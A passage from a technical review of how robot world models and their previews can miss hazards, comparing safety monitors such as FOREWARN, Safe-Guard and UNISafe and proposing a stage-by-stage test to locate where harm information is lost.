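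This works only if the description includes the fact that matters. The hand-written descriptions mostly cover which part of an object the gripper touches. If the arm's elbow were going to knock over a glass, a model trained on them would be unlikely to mention it, even if the latent states represented the fall.

Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, describe images decoded from the predictions. The percentages show how often each description matched what the robot did.

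| What the reader received | Reader | Cup | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent states encoded from the real later images | Trained on the descriptions | 92% | 77% |
| Predicted latent states | Trained on the descriptions | 87% | 75% |
| The real later images | GPT-4o, no extra training | 61% | 43% |
| Images decoded from predicted states | GPT-4o, no extra training | 36% | 33% |

The gap between 87% and 36% does not prove that the images leave out what the latent states contain, because only one of the readers had been trained for the task and GPT-4o did poorly even with real images. It is fairer to compare each reader's scores on real and predicted futures. On the cup task, switching from real to predicted futures lowered the trained reader's score by 5 points and GPT-4o's by 25. Prediction errors affect both readers, so decoding probably removed some detail as well, which is plausible for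 images of 64 by 64 pixels. GPT-4o may also be bad at interpreting blurry images. Telling these explanations apart would require training a reader on the decoded images as thoroughly as the other was trained on the latent states.

Wu and colleagues trace FOREWARN's remaining failures mainly to the world model, so improving the readout would not fix most of them. In a separate check of 20 runs per task, the world model's predictions were right 80% of the time for the cup and 75% for the bag.

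### When to act, ask or learn

FOREWARN always picks one of its six plans, even if the instruction is ambiguous or all six are bad. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) lets the robot ask for help in such cases. Its system predicts the results of ten plans, has a vision-language model describe them, merges identical descriptions and adds the option "none of the above". It then gives each option a probability and keeps those above a threshold.

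Conformal calibration on 80 example instructions sets the threshold so that the shortlist should include every correct option at least 85% of the time. The robot carries out a plan if it is the only option left, and asks the user a question if several remain. If only "none of the above" is left, a person corrects the movement by remote control, and the robot learns from the correction.

Language models tend to be overconfident in this role. Suppose the user wants a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and every plan uses the right-hand hole. A model asked to choose directly will probably pick that hole without considering that the user may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore first ask the model for the possible meanings θ of the instruction and their probabilities, and then compute

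P(y) = Σ_θ P(y | θ) P(θ)

for each option y. The probability that the user is left-handed now counts towards "none of the above".

Given vague instructions to put a cup in a bin, the robot succeeded in 35% of trials without selection and 50% with selection but no calibration. Clarifying questions raised the success rate to 65%, and learning from corrections raised it to 80%. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

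Unlike FOREWARN, this system reads decoded images, so it can't describe anything the decoder leaves out. Its 85% guarantee holds only if the world model's predictions are right and the descriptions are correct and complete. If one decision in ten involved a false description, the guaranteed rate would drop to 75%.

The descriptions can omit harms that the decoded video shows. For the cup task, the prompt limits the description to one sentence about the final image, stating whether the cup is upright in the left or right bin, on the border between them, or lying down. If the cup knocked over a glass on the way, the description would omit the accident even if the decoded video showed it perfectly. Someone who read only the text would not learn about it, although an engineer could fix this by changing the prompt.

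### A risk score that also uses the cameras

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts a risk check between a robot's controller and its motors. The controller is a world-action model, which generates both movements and predicted video. It proposes 16 commands at a time, and its video part then generates a rough picture of the result.

A small separate network called Safe-Guard receives the last predicted frame for each camera, the current camera images, the robot's state and all 16 commands. It estimates the risk of each command and of the whole sequence, and uses the highest estimate as the score. If the score reaches a threshold, the robot retreats a short way and plans again. The check takes 32 milliseconds, so it can run before every sequence. FOREWARN takes 3.7 seconds to write its descriptions and choose.

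Shan and colleagues created examples of hazards by altering recorded demonstrations, for example by lowering the hand into the table or loosening the grip so that an object slipped. They ran the altered commands and labelled the results from recorded events such as contacts and falls. This produced 25,434 labelled examples, 7,392 of them hazardous. Most labels therefore do not depend on whether a video looks safe to a person, which avoids one difficulty of training an honest reporter for the diamond vault.

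The simulation results below come from 400 trials in new scenes, covering four tasks that Safe-Guard had trained on. The real-robot results come from 60 runs in which the researchers staged a hazard.

| Check before each sequence of commands | Hazardous trials in simulation | Hazards on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 43 of 60 |
| Safe-Guard without predicted frames | 16.8% | 13 of 60 |
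| Monitor using latent states from a separate world model | 15.3% | 11 of 60 |
| Safe-Guard | 10.8% | 6 of 60 |

How often Safe-Guard stops the robot does not fully explain these results. In a smaller test with randomised scenes, Safe-Guard lowered hazardous trials from 27.5% to 10.0%, while rejecting the same share of commands at random lowered them only to 25.0%. On five ordinary tasks with the real robot, the success rate was 74.0% with Safe-Guard and 75.5% without it.

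But Safe-Guard's success does not show that the predicted video contained the hazards. In the reach for the plate, the current camera image shows the glass and the commands determine where the elbow will go. Safe-Guard could infer the collision from these alone, even if the predicted frame showed the glass still standing. Its own image network would then work like the maze robot's separate safety encoder. The version without predicted frames achieved 63% of the full system's reduction in hazards in simulation and 81% on the real robot.

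On a validation set, adding the predicted frames raised balanced accuracy by 4.8 points over the current images alone. Frames predicted for the controller's own actions instead of the commands under review added only 1.1 points, so the benefit comes mainly from seeing the result of the commands under review. The improvement over current images alone was 7.9 points for objects that slipped or fell and 2.6 points for unwanted contacts, which the robot's target position often already implies.

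This is a gain in usable information. The video part computes its frames from nearly the same inputs that Safe-Guard already receives, so the frames can add almost no information in the strict sense. But the video part has 800 million parameters and learned from a large video generator, while Safe-Guard has 1.7 million parameters. If a frame shows an object on the floor, Safe-Guard doesn't have to work out that the object will fall.

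The frames therefore seem to contain evidence of some hazards, especially falls. Shan and colleagues would have to train a reader on the frames alone to find out how much evidence they contain. The monitor that uses latent states comes closer to testing what a prediction represents, but its states come from a different world model.

Safe-Guard also reads finished pictures, not the video part's internal states. If those states represented a hazard that the last frame did not show, Safe-Guard could detect it only from the current images, the robot's state and the commands.

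### Pictures for a planner that does not use them

The planner in *LePlanner* works entirely with LeWorldModel's latent states. Its developers added decoders for inspection only, and no action depends on them. The developers trust the two-room task's decoder as evidence about the world model, but not the block-pushing task's blurry one.

Their test compares three pictures of the same moment. One is the real camera frame. For the second, they encode that frame and decode it again. The third is decoded from the latent state that the world model predicted. A glass on the table could appear in these pictures in several ways:

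| Real frame | Encoded and decoded | Predicted and decoded | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | Glass | Glass | The glass survived every stage |
| Glass | Glass | No glass | The latent dynamics lost it |
| Glass | No glass | No glass | The encoder dropped it or the decoder can't draw it |

In one two-room example, the pictures decoded from encoded real frames match those frames throughout. In the predicted pictures, the dot gets stuck at the dividing wall, while the real dot goes through the doorway. Because the decoder draws real states correctly, the error is almost certainly in the world model's prediction.

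In the block-pushing task, the picture is already blurry after encoding and decoding. *LePlanner* attributes any difference between this picture and the real frame to the decoder alone. That claim is too strong, because the picture would also be blurry if the encoder had dropped the missing detail.

The maze robot shows how similar the two failures can look. Suppose someone added a decoder and trained it to minimise the squared error of each pixel. The best picture for a given latent state would then be the average of all the scenes that could have produced that state. If the state contains nothing about the block, which is equally likely to be in any of seven cells, the decoder will draw a faint block in each cell, at one seventh of its normal darkness. A weak decoder that can't use the block's position would draw the same picture from a state that does contain it, so a viewer couldn't tell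 from the picture whether the model had failed to represent the collision or the decoder had failed to show it.

A probe for the block's position can help tell these cases apart, since its success would put the fault with the decoder.

A decoder can have a good overall score and still leave out an object. A glass that fills 20 by 20 pixels takes up less than 1% of a 224 by 224 image, so leaving it out hardly affects the average error. In the two-room task, little besides the dot changes from frame to frame, so the score is a much better measure of whether the decoder draws what matters.

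In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) used an added decoder to find out why a two-level planner failed. They extended LeWorldModel with an upper level that proposes intermediate goals, which the original planner then tries to reach. On block-pushing problems with the goal 50 steps away, adding the upper level lowered the success rate from 52.7% to 38.7%.

The decoded intermediate goals were blurry and showed no clear position for the block. The same decoder drew sharp pictures from ordinary latent states, which suggested that the problem lay in the goals. Errors measured without the decoder supported this. The first predicted goal had a squared error of 0.347 when the planner chose the actions, compared with 0.081 for real action sequences from the data. Keeping the search close to real sequences made the pictures sharper. When the planner also worked through a fixed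 list of goals, the success rate rose to 64.0%.

This decoder's pictures may look more accurate than the states the planner uses, which makes it less reliable as an inspection tool. Caselli and colleagues trained it partly on predicted latent states, with the real future image as the target, so it can learn to correct the predictor's regular mistakes. The researchers conclude only that a complete loss of visual information is unlikely, so a single small obstacle could still be lost.

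### Hazards without labels and facts without a trace

Safe-Guard performs worse on tasks it was not trained on. Its balanced accuracy was 92.1% on new examples from its main test set and 75.9% on four unseen tasks. On the unseen tasks, it reduced the share of hazardous trials from 29.8% to 17.3%, a 42% reduction, compared with a 60% reduction on familiar tasks. The unseen tasks did not necessarily involve new kinds of hazard, so an accident unlike any in its training could be even harder to detect.

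Some readers need no hazard labels, but so far they are less accurate. On 300 test questions, Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy was 94.2%, while GPT-6-Astra scored 72.5% without examples or predicted frames. With richer inputs and one example of each hazard type, the best general-purpose model reached 81.0%. These models often missed collisions when the commands were joint angles for two arms. When a knife was near a hand, their answers tended to depend on the knife regardless of where the hand was.

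An image decoder learns from ordinary camera frames, so it doesn't need hazard labels. It could show a falling glass even if nobody had thought to label that hazard, and a person would recognise the problem at once. But if the decoder was trained only on routine demonstrations, its training frames may not include a glass on its side, and it may draw an upright one instead.

Training on more labels can't recover a fact that is missing from the latent states. A language model attached to the maze planner's latent state would write almost the same sentence for a collision and a safe run, however many descriptions it had trained on. FOREWARN's world model should keep more detail, since it learned partly by reconstructing images. Even so, the descriptions were wrong for 8% of cup runs and 23% of bag runs when the latent states came from the real later images. The latent dynamics didn't cause those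 errors, but the test doesn't show whether the encoder lost the detail or the language model failed to read it.

Safe-Guard also receives the camera images, so it can sometimes compensate for information missing from the predictions. With only an ordinary colour camera, though, it would have as little direct evidence of the wax's temperature as Kim and colleagues' colour-only robot had.

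## What the cases share, and which remedies fit which failure

Choosing a remedy starts with finding which stage lost the information about the harm. A thermal camera shows the cooking robot how hot the wax is, but it would not help the maze robot, whose existing camera already captures the block that its encoder discards.

In Kim and colleagues' two cooking tasks, the failure was mainly in the sensors. When the filter had only a colour camera to judge heat, it failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, partly because the latent dynamics also got the effect of lifting wrong. In the maze, the encoder failed, and the planner-state filter separated none of Mootz and colleagues' 600 pairs of scenes. Uber's car detected the woman in Tempe 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified her, which resembles an encoder failure. It then predicted the wrong path for her, which resembles a dynamics failure.

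Clear examples of unreported harms are rarer. The theft in the diamond vault is one by assumption. The best example from a real system is the video generator LingBot-World 2.0. It often showed the camera passing through walls, although a small network reading its internal states missed only 2.4% of the dangerous commands. Uber's software also predicted the collision one second before the alarm sounded.

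Several cases remain unclassified because nobody has fairly compared the stages for a harm. Wan2.5 showed none of the documented accidents in 330 suitable cases, but no one probed its internal states. It is unclear from Cruise's log how strongly the car's network responded to the legs its camera recorded. FOREWARN's descriptions of the cup task were right 87% of the time from latent states and 36% from decoded images, but a different reader produced each set. The tests of motion generators did use equal readers, but they measured balance, which is not a harm, and the layers added at most 0.01 to the score.

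In most of these cases, the system did well on a broader measure that hid the missing fact. The colour-only model drew the pan's movements correctly, and the maze filter met its overall target for missed hazards.

### A procedure for locating a missed harm

The unclassified cases call for the same test, which compares readers of equal strength at each stage:

1. Collect plans and carry them out in a simulator, or on a real robot with harmless stand-ins. Label each plan by whether the harm happened.
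2. Train four readers to predict the label. One gets everything the sensors have delivered and the proposed actions, one gets the current latent state and the actions, one gets only the predicted latent states, and one gets only the preview. Give all four the same examples, the same choice of networks and the same amount of tuning.
3. Set each reader's threshold so that it flags the same share of harmless plans, say 5%. Otherwise, a reader could find more harms simply by warning more often.
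4. On new plans, take the harms that the preview reader misses and check which of the other readers find them.

The labels have to describe the outcome of the plan, not the present situation. In the rice task, Kim and colleagues found that a colour image held almost all the information needed to tell whether rice had already spilled (normalised information of 0.962), while a touch reading held much less (0.221). But touch was what helped the robot predict a spill, so an engineer who chose sensors using labels for the present would have removed the touch sensor.

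The last two readers do not receive the actions, because the prediction should already reflect them. A reader that had the actions could infer the harm from them even if the prediction did not show it. People should also check a sample of the previews, since a network may react to a faint smear that a person would overlook.

Suppose the preview reader misses 200 harms, and the other readers find these numbers of them:

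| Information given to the reader | Harms found | Harms newly lost | Stage responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings and actions | 150 | 50 | Sensors |
| Current latent state and actions | 120 | 30 | Encoder |
| Predicted latent states | 70 | 50 | Latent dynamics |
| Preview | 0 | 70 | Decoder or display |

If each set of harms contains the next, subtracting each from the one before shows how many harms were lost at each stage. The sensors lost 50, the encoder 30 and the latent dynamics 50, so 130 harms were unrepresented. The other 70 were represented but unreported. Even a perfect display of the predicted state would reveal only about a third of the missed harms. With a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the number of unreported harms is about 57 to 83.

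These counts are partly due to chance, since a reader that flags 5% of all plans at random will flag about 10 of the 200 harms. Correcting for this changes the four losses to about 53, 32, 53 and 63. The 200 harms are also a biased selection, because they are the ones that one preview reader missed. If a second preview reader, trained from a different random start, finds 25 of them, the preview did show those 25 and the count of unreported harms is too high.

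Weak readers distort the result more. Ghorbani found with compressed video that a weak probe can make information seem absent. If a poor sensor reader found only 100 of the 200 harms, the table would attribute 100 losses to the sensors and minus 20 to the encoder. A negative loss is impossible, so the engineer would at least see that there was a problem.

The harms found in the latent state also may not be a subset of those found in the raw images. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing can make information easier to use without creating any, so a reader may find a harm in the latent state that an equally strong reader missed in the images. Suppose this is true of 20 of the 120 harms found in the current state. Unless those were lucky guesses, the sensors captured information about at least 170 harms, so the sensors lost at most 30 and the encoder lost at least 50.

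No reader can fix missing labels. If a plan also melts a plastic spoon and nobody thought to record that, the plan counts as harmless and flagging it counts as a false alarm.

A count of harms found also treats a preview that omits a harm like one that makes the plan look safer than it is. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a measure that separates them, called pointwise usable information. For one case it is

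log₂ q(y | x) − log₂ q(y),

where q(y | x) is the probability that a reader gives to the true outcome y after seeing x, and q(y) is the probability without x. Suppose 10% of plans are harmful. For one harmful plan, the reader of the latent state estimates a 40% chance of harm, which is worth log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2 bits. The preview reader estimates 5%, which is worth −1 bit, so the preview is worse than no preview at all.

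### Remedies for each stage

In this table, "helps" means a remedy acts directly on losses at that stage, and "can help" means it works under conditions explained below.

| Remedy | Sensors | Encoder | Latent dynamics | Decoder or display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sensors | Helps | No | Can help | No |
| Extra training targets | No | Can help | Can help | Can help |
| Separate encoder | No | Helps | Helps | Helps |
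| Better decoder | No | No | No | Helps |
| Risk scores or questions put to the latent state | No | No | Can help | Helps |
| Closer human review | No | Can help | Can help | Can help |
| Uncertainty warnings | No | Rarely | Can help | Rarely |
| Limits that do not rely on the model | Can help | Can help | Can help | Can help |
| Tests built from incidents | Finds losses | Finds losses | Finds losses | Finds losses |

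**New sensors** let the robot measure things it otherwise could not. Training on their readings can also improve the model's dynamics. For example, the cooking robot's model learned from thermal camera readings that lifting the pan cools the wax. However, an encoder can discard the new readings as easily as the old ones, and a colour preview will not show them.

**Extra training targets** penalise a model for losing a chosen fact. Training to reconstruct thermal images raised the colour-only robot's lifts from 3 to 20 out of 20, but the camera still could not measure the wax's temperature. Kim and colleagues describe this as turning an unknown unknown into a known unknown, since the latent state now represents temperature, even if the input is not enough to estimate it accurately. The benefit depends on the target. Safety labels barely helped the maze's jointly trained encoder, which separated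 only 10% of the pairs. When Mootz and colleagues trained encoders to retain a cart's position in *Latent Safety Filters*, their estimated safety bound covered part of the track for 29 of 30 encoders. Without that target, it covered none of the track for any of the 29 encoders they could compare. An extra target can also improve the display if designers show the user the model's prediction of it.

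**A separate encoder** with its own classifier bypasses the planner's encoder, its dynamics and the preview. The maze's safety encoder separated 86% of the pairs, but it needed hazard labels. No encoder can recover what the sensors missed. The separate encoder should share as little as possible with the planner because, as Wang and colleagues point out, parts that share a representation and training data can fail together.

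A better decoder can show only what the predicted state contains, and in the vault case it would not reveal the theft. Risk scores or answers to questions, computed from the latent state, suit that kind of failure better if training produces a readout that accurately reflects what the state represents. A risk score computed from the current state and the actions can also avoid errors from faulty dynamics, but it cannot recover anything the encoder dropped.

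**Closer human review** helps if the person has another source of information, such as the live camera. Studying the preview for longer will not reveal a glass that is missing from it. A person can learn no more about the wax's temperature from a colour picture than the encoder can.

**Tests built from incidents** find failures at every stage if they run the whole chain from the sensors to the preview. They provide labelled harms for the readers and examples for training, but they do not repair anything themselves. They cover only accidents that someone has recorded or foreseen, such as the 909 cases used to test the video generators.

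### Repairs that leave the preview unchanged

If engineers give the cooking robot a thermal camera and keep the colour preview, the latent state now represents the overheating, but the preview still shows the person the same pan on the same hotplate. Making the harm visible takes a second repair, such as a predicted thermal image or a warning light.

The same thing can happen with the 200 missed harms. Suppose better training preserves all 80 harms that the encoder and the dynamics lost, but the decoder doesn't change. The predicted state then represents 150 of the harms instead of 70, but the preview still misses all 200. Anyone who judged the new model by its previews would conclude that the training had achieved nothing. Yet a warning light based on the predicted state could now catch as many as 150 of them, compared with at most 70 on the old model.

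This supports measuring each stage separately and building the warning readout early. A readout often takes fewer resources to build than a new world model, and it can benefit from later repairs to the world model once engineers retrain the readout on the new latent states.

### Warnings from the model's own uncertainty

Labelled hazards are scarce, so researchers would like a model to warn when it doesn't know what will happen. A common method trains several predictors on the same data and measures how much they disagree. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use the difference

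u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where each prediction is a probability distribution over the next latent state and H is a form of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If every predictor gives the same wide range of outcomes, u is zero. If each is sure of a different outcome, u is large. The measure is meant to respond to a lack of training data and ignore ordinary randomness.

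The UNISafe filter treats a prediction as a failure if the world model's uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold, so the robot learns to avoid unfamiliar situations. Conformal calibration sets the threshold using familiar runs. This limits how often the filter misclassifies familiar situations as unfamiliar, but not how many hazards it misses.

In a simulated test with 1,000 starting positions, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. It failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with a filter trained on known failures, and 20% with UNISafe. Compared with the known-failure filter, UNISafe raised successful runs only from 68% to 72%, while unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%, so much of the gain came from stopping runs that would otherwise have failed. UNISafe also overrode 38% of the robot's actions, compared with 7% for the known-failure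 filter.

Hansen and Wang tested three signals that need neither labels nor extra training:

- They decode a predicted latent state into an image, encode that image again and measure how far the result is from the original state.
- Their model produces each prediction by removing noise in steps, so they measure how much its estimate changes between the later steps.
- They repeat a prediction from different random noise and measure how much the results vary.

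Each of the three signals is divided by the typical amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes raise all three. On 9,000 clips from 200 simulated tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the quality of the predicted images, meaning that higher signals went with worse images. *MEND* reports a similarly useful detector, with an AUC of up to 0.80. But image quality is an average over the whole picture, and a missing glass hardly affects it.

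Hansen and Wang attribute these errors mainly to gaps in the training data. For ten unfamiliar tasks, they used the first signal to choose which situations to explore and collected 50 runs per task. Training on these runs raised the average planning score from 0.276 to 0.325, out of a maximum of 1. Training on runs by people or expert controllers raised it to 0.362. They note that the results come from one fairly small model and may not carry over to larger models or real robots.

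A model can also be wrong without showing any uncertainty. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car entering a slippery zone where it travels 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictors had all learned the same outdated speed, so they disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it, and the car crashed.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in models like DreamerV3. When a prediction began from an unfamiliar situation, disagreement started high but soon fell to its normal level, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing. The predictions seemed to drift back towards situations common in training. The end of a long preview could therefore look familiar and certain when it was badly wrong. UNISafe reduces this risk by judging each step from the present state and action as well as the result. In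 a test with a simulated car, this approach recognised 95% of unsafe states, compared with 56% for a method that judged only whether the latent state looked familiar.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the error after it happens. At each step, they compare the predicted latent state with the one that the encoder computes from the new observation. Recent errors set a radius q, and the filter uses the worst safety value within that distance of the next prediction ẑ:

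V̄(ẑ) = the minimum of V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q.

When errors exceed the radius more often than intended, the radius grows, up to a fixed maximum. A decoder can also draw the worst state the search finds. In one simulated run, the resulting image showed a vase toppling. Such an image would be a useful second preview beside the ordinary one.

In 480 runs testing the method, a real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the model received camera images ten steps late, the best competing filter rescued half as many failing runs as this method did. In ordinary conditions, all the filters rescued many runs. The method took about 40 milliseconds per step instead of 18 and left more tasks unfinished in simulation. It could also respond only after the model had made an error, and for a glass beside the arm's elbow, the first informative error may come when the glass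 falls.

None of these warnings is reliable when the encoder has dropped the dangerous fact. Mootz and colleagues show why with two quantities, of which the encoder keeps only x₁:

ẋ₁ = u + c x₂ and ẋ₂ = b x₁ − a x₂.

The dots mark rates of change, and u is now the robot's action. If c is zero, x₂ has no effect on x₁, so the model can predict its latent state perfectly from the action. Several predictors would agree, and their predictions would match the encoder's next output. If a is negative, x₂ can meanwhile grow without limit. The model's confidence is justified for everything it represents, but it doesn't represent x₂.

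The same applies to the maze robot. A decoder would draw a scene without a definite block, and the encoder would turn that scene back into nearly the same latent state, so even Hansen and Wang's first signal would probably stay low. The rice bottle is different, because several well-trained predictors might all assign a spill a probability of about one half. Since they agree, u would be zero, although the predicted chance of a spill is a good reason to stop.

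### Limits that do not rely on the model

A cap on speed or force works even if every part of the world model is wrong, as long as the robot measures and controls its own motion correctly. A moving arm's energy grows with the square of its speed, so slowing the elbow from 1 metre per second to 0.25 cuts its energy to a sixteenth. It also gives a person four times as long to stop the arm. But the cap slows every reach, including harmless ones, so an 80-centimetre reach takes 3.2 seconds instead of 0.8.

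A slow elbow can still push a glass off the table. Suppose the glass weighs 300 grams and starts to slide at about 1.2 newtons. A force cap would have to be lower than that to protect the glass, but the arm needs about 4.9 newtons to hold up a 500-gram plate, so it could not do its task under that cap. A separate, lower limit on contact force at the elbow would avoid this conflict, but it would require touch sensors there.

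Other hazards need other limits. For the wax, a timer could make the robot lift the pan after a fixed number of seconds. That time would have to be short enough for the hottest hotplate the robot might use, so food would be undercooked on cooler ones. Limits on speed or force would not keep the diamond in the vault.

Mootz and colleagues provide a rough measure of how many more safe actions a filter must refuse if it ignores the scene. They trained a filter on the ball's position and velocity alone, with no camera or world model. To keep accepted hazards to about 2%, it had to refuse 56% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the safety encoder. When they tightened the target to 0.2%, the figures rose to 84% and 28%. Unlike a simple cap, this filter learned from hazard labels. But a fixed rule that doesn't account for the block also has to be cautious everywhere.

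Such limits are most useful as a backstop for harms that nobody has labelled. They should be loose enough for ordinary work and tight enough to keep an unexpected collision from causing serious injury.

### Whether the division depends on the reader

A good objection to dividing harms into unrepresented and unreported ones is that the division may describe the engineer's tools as much as the world model. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* calls usable information "observer-relative", and Xu and colleagues define it for a chosen family of readers. If a small probe can't detect the falling glass in a latent state and a larger one can, the harm changes from unrepresented to unreported although nothing in the robot has changed.

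This is largely correct for continuous latent states, and it means there is no single true count of unreported harms. In the 200-harm example, a stronger reader might find 95 harms in the predicted state instead of 70. The additional 25 would then count as failures of the decoder rather than the dynamics.

Better readers mostly move harms from "unrepresented" to "unreported", because finding a harm in the model is stronger evidence than failing to find it. The "unreported" label is therefore firm when the evidence is good, but "unrepresented" usually means that nobody has found the harm in the model yet.

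Some harms are undetectable to any reader limited to latent states and actions. In Mootz and colleagues' example, such a reader cannot recover x₂ if c is zero. If c is tiny but not zero, a reader can calculate x₂ as (ẋ₁ − u)/c, but even slight noise makes the result useless. With c at 0.001, an error of 0.01 in the measured ẋ₁ becomes an error of 10 in x₂. The maze is close to this limit, since moving the block changed the planner-state classifier's score by at most 0.00016.

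In practice, engineers can set limits in advance on the monitor that reads the predicted state. They know roughly how large a monitor the robot can run, how many labelled examples they can collect and how many false alarms users will tolerate. If the best monitor within those limits finds the harm, they can add a warning to the preview. If it doesn't, they need to look for the failure earlier in the chain, even if a much larger network might one day find the harm in the predicted state.
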